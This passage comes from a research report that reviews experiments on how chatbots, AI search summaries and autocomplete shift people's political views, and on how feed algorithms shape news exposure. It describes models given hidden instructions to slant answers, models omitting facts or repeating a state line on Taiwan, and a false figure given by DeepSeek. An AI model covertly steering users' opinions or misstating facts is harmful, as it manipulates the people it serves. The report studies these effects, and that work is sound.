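This experiment is unusually relevant to the fragmentation argument because the comparison group read Wikipedia, a source people already use. It therefore measured the model's effect on opinions relative to Wikipedia's, which is close to what the fourth premise requires. But it covered only two events, and the researchers measured opinions right after participants read the text.

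Slanted summaries above search results have a similar influence. In an experiment reported in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock results pages on four public debates. Those who saw an AI summary moved towards its position, compared with those who saw none. The size of the effect depended partly on how familiar people were with the issue and how much they trusted AI.

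Writing assistants can change their users' opinions. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what its users wrote and their answers to a survey afterwards. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments with 2,582 people in total. According to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, people moved about half a point towards the assistant's view on a five-point scale, even when they didn't accept its suggestions. Most of them didn't notice the bias or its influence.

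Velez and colleagues tested a hidden slant over a longer period. They built their own chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they switched some users to a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Eight weeks later, these users' views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations relative to users of the ordinary version, barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants had one conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their view, and their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations.

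Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are very persuasive once a persuasive conversation begins, but that such conversations rarely arise naturally. Only 60% of users with the slanted version received a comment about basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to create more openings. But rarity can't fully explain the small effect. If the entire effect came from that 60%, their views moved by an average of about 0.057, only a sixth of the effect of open argument. The comments were also brief asides, and the average user received no more than three.

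That experiment is a good guide to answers like Qwen's on Taiwanese cuisine, which mentioned the island's political status unprompted, but less so to cases where the user raises the subject by asking whether Taiwan is a country. A smaller test on the same platform is closer to those cases. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either positive or balanced. The positive version made views of social media 0.168 standard deviations more favourable, and 0.101 standard deviations of that shift remained three weeks later.

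These are the main results side by side:

| Experiment | What the comparison group had | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open persuasion | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36–42% left after a month (GPT-4o) |
| Velez and colleagues, open persuasion | A chat about autumn | 0.36 standard deviations | Measured once |
| Velez and colleagues, slanted chat about social media | A balanced chat | 0.168 standard deviations | 0.101 after three weeks |
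| Shu and colleagues, ordinary AI summaries | Wikipedia | 0.14 standard deviations | Measured once |
| Velez and colleagues, slanted asides | The ordinary chatbot | 0.034 standard deviations, after eight weeks | No later measurement |

A slanted answer on a subject the user chose to discuss therefore seems to have less than half the effect of open persuasion, but several times the effect of a passing remark.

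### Omissions and refusals

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether people notice what a chatbot's political answer leaves out. Most people probably wouldn't, since participants in the autocomplete experiments missed a bias that researchers had deliberately built into the suggestions. An omission is harder to spot than a biased suggestion because the reader has to know the missing fact already.

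The effects of omissions are also hard to measure. If a model's answer leaves out that Taipei disputes Beijing's reading of UN Resolution 2758, readers may hold the same views after the answer as before it, so a before-and-after test would record no effect. Researchers could detect the effect only by comparing these readers with people who had read a source that mentioned the dispute.

Refusals are easier to see, but users dislike them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer,"* Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 exchanges with an AI system. People were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. False answers fell in between, even though people rated them as less accurate than correct ones. When a system refused some questions, people rated its other answers as no more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

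*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbots' restrictions, found that partly complying with a request damaged users' opinions less than half as much as directly refusing it. A company that wants to satisfy both a censor and its customers therefore has a commercial reason to omit information rather than refuse, although users are less likely to notice that something is missing.

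Neither study shows whether a refusal sends people to another source. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who strongly wanted definite answers tended to look for less information when a matter was unclear, so some people may give up after a refusal. Their own experiment left out political questions, and its refusals were stock statements that the model could not answer. A user who suspects censorship might react differently, perhaps by becoming curious.

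### Do people resist a foreign model?

Americans who were told a model was Chinese showed no detectable difference in how far it moved their views, compared with those told it was American, in Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), *The persuasive power of large language models*. The study tested whether people discount answers from a rival country's model, which would limit its influence abroad. All 403 participants debated GPT-4o, but half believed it was an American product called DiscoveryAI and half believed it was a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. The Chinese label did lower people's trust in the model's intentions before the conversation.

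The average shift was about 10 points out of 100, but the study had no control group that went without a persuasive conversation, so some of that shift could have happened anyway. The study could also have missed a modest difference between the labels. More importantly, the debates were about government surveillance and whether social media makes people stupid. An American might be much more suspicious of a Chinese chatbot that defended Beijing's claim to Taiwan, because the Chinese government has an obvious interest in that issue.

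Results from Americans may not apply to Chinese users. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* describes research linking Chinese users' trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT to their national identity. If patriotic users trust a domestic model more, its answers could affect them more than a foreign model's would.

Differences between actual models had little effect on people's views of ordinary policy questions. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans talked with one of six models, including DeepSeek's V3.1, about policy proposals or, in the control group, about travel. Discussing the proposals changed people's views, but the researchers found no reliable difference between the models' effects. The proposals covered American taxes, benefits, climate and voting, along with the design of chatbots. DeepSeek has little reason to make its model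 favor a position on these topics, so the result can't be extended to Xinjiang or Taiwan.

Hewitt and colleagues also compared the experiment's results with those of earlier meetings in which citizens discussed the same proposals with one another. Views tended to move in similar directions in both settings, but the meetings brought Democrats and Republicans closer together and the private conversations with models did not.

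Telling people that a model is biased against their side reduces its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. The conversations reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When people had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party, the reduction was 0.86 points, or 28% less. People who read the warning also argued back more.

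This resembles the advance warnings about outsiders that members of an echo chamber receive in Nguyen's account. A government could use the same tactic against foreign chatbots, and the experiment suggests that it would weaken their influence without ending it, though years of hostile messages might weaken it more than a single warning.

The evidence is mixed on whether warnings about a domestic model's slant would also help. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people who saw a chatbot's manipulative tactics pointed out during the conversation moved 3.3 points towards its goal, compared with 15.3 for those who didn't. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a short general warning beforehand helps. But warnings had no effect in the autocomplete experiments. People may find it easier to resist a chatbot that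 argues with them than wording that autocomplete suggests as they write.

### From paid studies to ordinary use

Several features of these experiments exaggerate how much chatbots influence people in daily life. Researchers choose the subject, pay people to discuss it and usually measure their views minutes later. In the election experiments, participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot. Their participants averaged seven turns when they needed only two to earn their fee, but they had already agreed to take part.

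Experiments could also understate the effect of repeated use. Most test people once with an unfamiliar chatbot, whereas regular users know their chatbot and may see the same framing many times. Daniel Karell, senior author on the study of historical summaries, says its modest effects "could compound" with frequent use (in AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*).

There is little evidence so far that a chatbot's influence on people's beliefs grows with repeated use. In the eight-week experiment, people's trust in the chatbot rose slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, but weekly surveys showed no growing effect on their views of basic income. However, users received so few comments on the subject that the experiment hardly tests the effect of reading a slanted answer every week. People can also keep making errors they learned from AI after they stop using it,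 at least in some tasks. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people who had worked with a biased assistant on a simulated medical diagnosis continued to make its mistakes without it.

Experience might also teach people to distrust a bad source. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with reasoning questions that had definite answers. Each person had five conversations with an assistant that argued for a particular answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people came to trust an assistant that had given good advice 67% of the time and one that had given bad advice 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the helpful one. People started with high trust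 and lost it only when they saw evidence of errors.

### Answers about foreign affairs

People rarely get such feedback about foreign affairs. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad directions soon finds out, but a reader in Nairobi who gets a false account of a protest in Xinjiang may never see anything that contradicts it. Jones and colleagues also found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only when people were already confident of their answer, and few people are confident about the details of another country's disputes.

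*The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots to find information, found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right one. None of these experiments used questions about foreign affairs, so applying their results to that subject is an inference.

The effect should also depend on whether an answer concerns an opinion or an unfamiliar fact. The earlier formula for the gap between two blocs assumed that people who ask move a tenth of the way towards the answer. The 9.4-point shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured would cover nearly a fifth of the distance from the middle of the scale to full agreement. About 40% of that shift lasted a month, so about 8% of the distance would remain. Based on the social media test, a slanted answer that doesn't openly try to persuade might move people about 5% of the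 way, measured after three weeks. With those figures, and the same assumptions about how many people ask, the gap in the example would grow by 0.006 to 0.04 points on a ten-point scale.

Answers about an unfamiliar fact could have a much larger effect. If those who asked moved halfway towards the answer, roughly in line with the 48% of people whom the consistently wrong assistant persuaded, the gap would grow by 0.06 to 0.26 points. This is a rough upper estimate, because that assistant was trying to convince people in a conversation, and nobody has measured how long such beliefs last. People with little interest in a foreign dispute may also forget the answer quickly, or never ask.

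Models may therefore change what people believe happened in a distant dispute more than which side they support. For example, few people outside Taiwan had any figure in mind for the petition against President Lai, so they had little reason to doubt the false one DeepSeek gave.

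## What did research on recommender systems and echo chambers find?

Fears that software would divide what people know are older than chatbots. In *Republic.com* (2001), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that the internet would let people put together a "Daily Me", a personal newspaper with only the subjects and opinions they already liked. He argued that citizens of a democracy need some shared experiences and some exposure to views they haven't chosen to hear.

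Sunstein worried mostly about people's own choices, but the activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser argued in *The Filter Bubble* (2011) that software would choose for them. Search engines and social media would learn what each person liked, show more of it and hide the rest, creating "a unique universe of information for each of us". In one example, two friends searched Google for "BP" during the company's 2010 oil spill, and one got news while the other got information for investors. Neither had asked for different results, and they wouldn't have known about the difference without comparing screens.

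The filter-bubble hypothesis holds that ranking software narrows what people see without their actively choosing it. It would be wrong if few people got one-sided news, or if those who did had sought it out. Even if it were right, it would matter little for shared knowledge unless one-sided news also changed what people believed.

### How many people get one-sided news?

Only small minorities get all their news from one political side. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* (2022), a Reuters Institute review of earlier research, describes a 2020 survey in seven countries. In Britain, about 2% of people used only left-leaning outlets and 5% used only right-leaning ones. The United States was the only country where more than 10% relied on partisan outlets alone. In every country, far more people regularly read no online news. Records of what people opened gave similar results. During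 Britain's 2019 election, about 2% of Labour voters and 4% of Conservative voters had one-sided online news diets.

Large broadcasters partly explain these low figures. Someone can read a strongly partisan newspaper and still watch the BBC, which has viewers from every party. Data from a single platform can't show that a person is in an echo chamber, because someone who hears one side on Twitter may hear the other on television.

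In the United States, however, television segregates more people into partisan news audiences than the internet does. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, tracked tens of thousands of Americans each month from 2016 to 2019. They classed people as segregated if at least half of their news time went to partisan sources on one side. On average, about 17% of American adults were segregated through television and about 4% through websites. Cable channels show every viewer the same programmes, so personalised ranking can't explain the larger figure.

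Both percentages depend heavily on the definition of "partisan". They fell to about 9% for television and 1% online when Muise and colleagues raised the threshold to three-quarters of a person's news time, stopped counting CNN as left-leaning and included only the most partisan websites.

One-sided online news diets were also short-lived. About 21% of people who had a left-leaning online news diet in one month kept it the next month, and 2% kept it for six months. The figures for right-leaning diets were 29% and 6%. Television viewers with one-sided news diets were between 4.5 and 10 times as likely to keep them for six months.

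Such studies may still understate political sorting, because they often count every visit to a news site. A liberal and a conservative who only check football scores on the same site are counted as sharing a news source, even though neither learns about politics there. Mangold, Schoch and Stier (2024), in *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure*, separated political articles from other news in the browsing histories of more than 7,000 people in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Britain and the United States. People sorted themselves by ideology more strongly when they read about politics, and even more strongly when they stayed on the page.

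One of their measures, the isolation index, compares the audiences of the sites that conservatives and liberals visit. If conservatives visit sites where, on average, 65% of the visits come from conservatives, and liberals visit sites where 35% do, the index is the difference, 0.3. It would be 0 if both groups used the same sites equally, and 1 if they had no site in common. Segregation researchers have traditionally treated 0.3 as a sign of enclaves. The index for political news in the United States approached 0.3 when Mangold and colleagues counted only visits of at least two minutes.

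Few people read that much political news, though. In each of the six countries, at least half the participants never spent two minutes on a political article during the three months of tracking. The tracking did not cover smartphone apps, so some participants may have read more than it recorded.

There is also little sign that online audiences are steadily drifting apart. In *Polarization of news diets over time*, Kmetty, Stefkovics and colleagues (2026) studied Google browsing records shared by 618 Hungarians, some dating back to 2018. Political news drew slightly more partisan audiences than news in general, but this partisan sorting did not grow over the five years, which included two national elections, the pandemic and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sample was too small to detect modest changes around any one event. Kmetty and colleagues also cite American research that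 found a larger shift, with the overlap between Democrats' and Republicans' online news diets shrinking from 65% in 2015 to 50% in 2016, an election year.

### Do recommendations narrow what people see?

Most of the evidence on recommendations contradicts Pariser. According to the Reuters Institute, people who reach news through search engines and social media generally get slightly more varied news than they would find for themselves. This is less surprising given that the median Briton in 2021 used only two offline news sources and one online source a week. Even a heavily personalised feed can add to that, and people also come across news while using Facebook for something else.

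Mangold and colleagues, however, found that liberals' and conservatives' political reading differed most when they used a search engine or went directly to a site, and least when they arrived through web portals. Facebook and Twitter fell in between. Partisans may use search engines to find a story or outlet they already have in mind, in which case the difference would come from their own choices.

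People who watch partisan videos also get partisan recommendations, so it is hard to tell from observing people alone how much of their viewing is due to the recommender and how much to their own preferences. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used automated accounts, or bots, to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The bots first watched videos from a real person's history, so that YouTube would make recommendations as if to that person. One bot then watched the videos the person had actually watched next, while the "counterfactual" bots ignored the person's later choices and followed YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule.

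On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan content than those that copied people's choices. The difference was largest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. The researchers also switched bots with partisan histories to moderate videos. Within about 30 videos, the recommendations beside the player no longer reflected those histories, although recommendations on the home page changed more slowly.

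People who watch a lot of partisan video on YouTube therefore seem to seek most of it out. But Hosseinmardi and colleagues studied YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019, so their results can't show whether the earlier version radicalised people, as it was reputed to. They also took each person's tastes as given. If a recommendation introduced someone to a partisan channel years ago and they have watched it ever since, that viewing would count as personal preference.

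A recommender system can also favour one side for all users, which is different from putting each user in a bubble. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reports a test with 360 bots whose viewing histories ranged from far left to far right. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026) reports a skew towards Republican content that the popularity of the videos and channels did not explain. Such a slant could move a platform's whole audience in one direction without dividing it, so researchers who look only for differences between users would miss it.

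### What happened when researchers changed people's feeds?

The largest experiments on attitudes took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American election. Academics ran them with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. Meta could not block publication, and the lead academics had the final say on the analysis.

Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, ran an experiment that reduced how much content people saw from their own political side. They first measured what American users normally saw. The median user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Most of the content was not about public affairs, with political posts and news each making up about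 7% of what the median user saw.

The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and moved all content from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of a randomly chosen group from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Such content fell to 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear political leaning than from sources on the other side.

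The change had no detectable effect on any of the eight attitudes that Nyhan and colleagues had planned to measure, including hostility between parties, how extreme people's views were and belief in false claims. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone in the middle of a group past about 5% of its members.

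Cutting like-minded content by a third is a milder test than removing it, and users partly compensated by engaging with a larger share of the like-minded posts they still saw. Facebook had also been choosing what they saw for years before the experiment. If like-minded content had already hardened their views, three months of seeing somewhat less of it might not have softened them.

In another experiment in the project, Guess and colleagues (2023) spent three months showing some Facebook and Instagram users the newest posts first instead of using the ranking algorithm. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this chronological feed substantially changed the political content that users saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

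Meta introduced emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation, which makes this result harder to interpret. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that these measures had temporarily made the algorithm better at keeping out unreliable news. If so, Guess and colleagues were comparing the chronological feed with this temporary version for part of the experiment, and their result may not apply to Facebook's usual algorithm.

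This criticism is less damaging to the experiment on like-minded content, because the emergency measures applied to both groups, and the groups still differed in how much like-minded content they saw. But if the measures had already removed the most inflammatory posts from everyone's feed, showing people less content from their own side would have made less difference than usual.

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided such problems by building an imitation of YouTube. In three experiments, participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then repeatedly chose the next one from four recommendations. Three of the four were on the same side as the video they had just watched in the slanted version, compared with two in the balanced version. A fourth experiment tested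 the "rabbit hole" theory by showing some people increasingly extreme videos.

Across the four experiments, with 8,883 participants in total, slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed. The recommendations had no substantial effect on people's views of the policies, their hostility to the other party or their trust in the media. The starting video did shift the views of moderates, so the surveys could detect a change.

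The two versions differed little, though, because even the balanced one always offered two videos from each side. Someone who chose at random would have watched only about half a video more from their starting side in the slanted version. Each session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes. Liu, Hu and colleagues accept that their experiments can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people.

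### Experiments that did find effects

Changing the tone of a feed may matter more than changing which side its posts come from. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) as they scrolled. It moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes either up or down. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

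This result is compatible with the Facebook experiment. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, most of which was probably family news, jokes and hobbies, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected the posts most likely to cause hostility. The effect was also small. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 20 points, a two-point change would be 0.1 standard deviations, slightly too small for the Facebook experiment to rule out.

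Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm without the company's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks. Because 24% of them had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

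Switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. Neither change affected which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other party.

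The contents of the feeds may explain why turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who turned it on began to follow more conservative activists. People who turned it off kept following the accounts they had already found, so they still saw posts from many of the same people.

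If Facebook's algorithm influences people the same way, Guess and colleagues would have missed it, since they only switched the algorithm off for people who already had it. But Gauthier and colleagues tested a different platform with a different owner, and only 1,206 people in their sample began on the chronological feed. These people had rejected the default, so they may have reacted to the algorithm differently from most users. The researchers adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but they could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a strong wish to control one's own feed.

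These are the results side by side:

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less like-minded content on Facebook | Three months | None detected |
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | Three months | None detected |
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube | 15 to 30 minutes | None of substance |
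| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved up or down on X | Ten days | About 2 points out of 100 in feelings towards the other party |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on at X | Seven weeks | 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative opinions |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off at X | Seven weeks | None detected |

### Why do the findings conflict?

The results of the Facebook and X experiments are more consistent than their headlines make them seem. Switching on X's algorithm had a combined effect of 0.12 standard deviations, about the smallest effect the Facebook experiment could rule out. Both experiments found no change in hostility between parties. The effects in the X experiment were on opinions about current events, such as the Trump investigations. Those opinions are probably easier to change than feelings about a party someone has opposed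 for years.

Findings conflict more in the wider literature, largely because researchers use the term "echo chamber" for different things. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared 129 studies in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*. Studies often found evidence of echo chambers when they looked for homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, or used computational methods such as mapping networks of accounts. Surveys and studies of the content people encounter across their media tended to challenge the idea that echo chambers exist.

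Both kinds of study can be right about the same person. A woman might follow 100 political accounts on X, 90 of which share her views, and also watch the evening news on a public broadcaster. A map of her connections on X would show her deep inside a like-minded cluster, while a survey of her news sources would show that she regularly hears from both sides.

Neither method measures whether a person trusts what they hear from the other side, so neither can detect an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. The Reuters Institute cites research which found that seeing opposing views on social media made some partisans more polarised. Distrust could explain that, but so could the quality of the posts, since an insulting argument can put off even an open-minded reader.

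Hartmann and colleagues find that the research focuses heavily on the United States, and they call for more work on multi-party systems and countries outside the Global North. The Reuters Institute describes the United States as an extreme outlier among rich democracies because its politicians, media and public are unusually polarised. American results may therefore overstate the problem of echo chambers in Germany or Denmark, which have strong public broadcasters, and could understate it in countries with neither strong public broadcasters nor a free press.

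Another weakness of short experiments is that they change one person's feed and leave the rest of society as it was. Suppose an algorithm rewards angry posts, and politicians and newspapers become angrier to attract attention. People with a chronological feed will read those angrier politicians and newspapers too, so comparing them with people who have the algorithmic feed will not capture this effect. An experiment that lasts a few weeks also cannot show how small influences add up over ten years.

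Leaving a platform entirely is a larger change, and experiments that tested it found some political effects. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced users' polarisation. In 2020, deactivation appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These experiments can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because people who leave Facebook also lose contact with friends, groups and news there.

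The case against Pariser's original hypothesis is therefore fairly strong, at least in rich democracies. Few people there get only one-sided news, and those who do have usually chosen it. The evidence is much weaker for the broader claim that recommender systems have no political influence. X's algorithm changed some people's opinions within weeks by pushing a whole audience in one direction, which is not the effect Pariser feared.

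### Division within countries and between them

Nearly all of this research is about whether people in the same country share news sources and opinions, so it can't show what people in different countries share. Suppose that everyone in two neighbouring countries watches only their own national broadcaster. Researchers who studied either country alone would find no segregation (an isolation index of zero), even though the two publics had no source in common.

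Public broadcasters may have this double effect. The BBC gives Labour and Conservative voters a shared source, which is one reason so few Britons have one-sided news diets, but it does much less to give Britons and Russians a shared source.

Kmetty and colleagues' choice of websites also shows how national this research is. They wanted to study Hungary's domestic politics, so they left out foreign outlets such as the BBC and CNN, along with Hungarian-language sites based in other countries. That was reasonable for their purpose, but those sources would have been the most informative about what Hungarians have in common with people elsewhere.

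The research also largely assumes a free press. The Reuters Institute's review argues that in a liberal democracy with diverse media, the supply of news alone could hardly create echo chambers on most important issues, so it focuses on how platforms distribute news and what people choose. In mainland China, where the state controls publishers and blocks many foreign sites, supply is an obvious cause of one-sided news. The tracking studies by Muise and colleagues, Mangold and colleagues, and Kmetty and colleagues covered only the United States and six European countries, so they provide no estimate for China or Russia.

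The experiment on X included one question that divides blocs, the war in Ukraine. Switching on the algorithm made American users 0.12 standard deviations more favourable to the Kremlin's position. Among those users, 40.9% did not have a positive view of President Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Most of the changes in opinion seem to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably.

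If that pattern is real, the algorithm would have increased disagreement about Ukraine among Americans while moving the average American slightly closer to Moscow's view. Researchers would then find growing division if they studied polarisation within the United States, but a narrowing gap if they compared American and Russian opinion.

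## Would region-specific models divide blocs more than recommender systems did?

A model that gave a whole country one government's position would work rather like X's algorithm, which moved its American users in a conservative direction. Critics of recommender systems mostly feared that software would instead sort neighbours into separate bubbles. The risk of division between blocs could be greater with models than with feeds in some respects and smaller in others.

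### Writing answers instead of choosing posts

A feed can show only what somebody has posted, so a government that wants its line to appear there has to keep people writing posts. In China, government workers produce about 448 million distracting or pro-government social media posts a year, according to political scientist Roberts's *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017). A model doesn't need such a workforce because, once a company has trained it to follow the official line, it can restate that line for anyone who asks, even on a question nobody has posted about.

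A model can also settle a dispute that its sources leave open. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) gave a model conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman army in 1462. When they asked only for a summary, the model often gave one side's version and scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality. It scored 1.00 when they told it to preserve the disagreement and say who claimed what. An AI judge gave both scores, and the second instruction almost spells out the judge's criteria, so the perfect score means little. The low score is more worrying because ordinary users are much more likely to ask for a plain summary.

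Chatbots also expose people to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026). This narrowing reduces what blocs know in common when each bloc's chatbots leave out different things. If every chatbot drew on the same narrow range, people in different countries would have more knowledge in common, though they would all miss the same things.

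### One line for everyone who asks

Few people get one-sided news from their feeds, and those who do have usually sought it out. A regional model that repeated the official line on Taiwan would give it to every user who asked, including moderates and people who rarely follow the news. But a feed shows political posts even to people who came for holiday photos, whereas a chatbot usually covers politics only when someone asks. Regional models would therefore present political topics more uniformly than feeds do, but probably to fewer people.

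Readers are also less likely to find out where those answers came from. Many chatbots and AI summaries list their sources, but people seldom open them. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* describes a March 2025 Pew Research Center study in which Google users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above the results. They ended their browsing on the results page 26% of the time with a summary and 16% without one. A user who never opens the links may not notice that one leads to a state news agency.

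When a model answers from its training data, the user gets no link to the source. Zuckerman, in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, considers the influence of training data more insidious than direct censorship, because Chinese state media affected the answers of American models whose developers had no orders to follow Beijing's line. Users of a feed can't see why it chose a post either, but they can usually see who posted it.

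### User choice and state rules

People's own choices explain much of the partisan video they watch on YouTube. But users of a Chinese chatbot can't escape China's content rules by asking about different things. Even so, censorship in China depends partly on what people choose to do.

Roberts divides Chinese censorship into fear, friction and flooding. Fear of punishment mainly affects journalists, activists and others with large audiences. Friction affects everyone else by making information slower or more expensive to reach, but not impossible. Flooding buries unwelcome news under other material, such as the 448 million posts.

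The Great Firewall is the best-known example of friction. Surveys that Roberts cites found that only 3% to 5% of urban residents used a VPN to get around it, and that only half of internet users knew it existed. Many who knew about VPNs but didn't use one said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear. The surveys are at least about a decade old, so VPN use may have changed, but they show how a small inconvenience can keep most people away from foreign sources.

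Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied the effect of removing this inconvenience by giving some of 1,800 university students in Beijing free tools to bypass the Firewall for 18 months. Nearly half of the students given the tools never used them, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

Some students also received four months of encouragement, including news quizzes with small cash prizes and newsletters about foreign websites. They began to read foreign news and continued after the prizes stopped. About 23% of these newly exposed students later paid to keep their access. They seem to have underestimated the value of foreign news until they tried it, since neither fear nor a lack of interest in politics had kept them from reading it.

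A chatbot could make this kind of censorship more effective, because an instant answer in good Chinese gives people even less reason to open a VPN. This is an inference, since both sources predate chatbots. Friction works less well during a crisis or when censorship suddenly becomes visible, because people then make the effort to get around it. Roberts calls this its "Achilles heel" in Stanford APARC's *China's Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. When China blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, users accustomed to it downloaded what Roberts and a colleague believe were millions of VPNs, and many went on to visit other blocked sites.

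OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, so most people there were not in the habit of using it when the Firewall blocked it. If Russia, where many people use foreign chatbots, suddenly banned them, the reaction might be more like the one to the Instagram block.

### An illustrative estimate

The earlier formula compared the models' answers with what people already believed. To compare them with the sources people would otherwise have used, suppose that everyone in two blocs starts with the same belief, b, on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimate needs five more quantities:

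- u is the share of each bloc that uses its regional model.
- q is the share of those users who ask about the contested question.
- e is the fraction of the distance that people move from their starting belief towards what they read.
- d is the distance between the two models' positions.
- d0 is the distance between the sources people used before.

Someone who reads an older source with position s0 ends up at b + e × (s0 − b). Someone who asks a model with position s ends up at b + e × (s − b). The difference between the two is e × (s − s0). Only a share u × q of each bloc makes the switch, so the bloc's average moves by u × q × e × (s − s0). Subtracting one bloc's movement from the other's gives the growth in the gap between them:

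u × q × e × (d − d0).

All the numbers below are invented. In each case, 40% of people use the model (u = 0.4) and those who ask move a tenth of the way towards its answer (e = 0.1).

| Invented case | q | d | d0 | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs used the same sources before, and few users ask | 0.1 | 60 | 0 | +0.24 |
| The same, but half the users ask | 0.5 | 60 | 0 | +1.2 |
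| The older sources already differed somewhat | 0.5 | 60 | 20 | +0.8 |
| The older sources differed as much as the models do | 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| The older sources differed more than the models do | 0.5 | 60 | 80 | −0.4 |

The first result is small because it averages over everyone, including the 96% who never asked. The 4% in each bloc who did ask would end up 6 points apart, with each side moving 3 points if the models were equally far from the starting belief. For each person reached, a regional model in this example would therefore have about as much influence as X's algorithm, which would have moved its users' political opinions by 2.4 points if those opinions had a standard deviation of 20. The regional models would widen the gap between blocs more because they would move their users in opposite directions.

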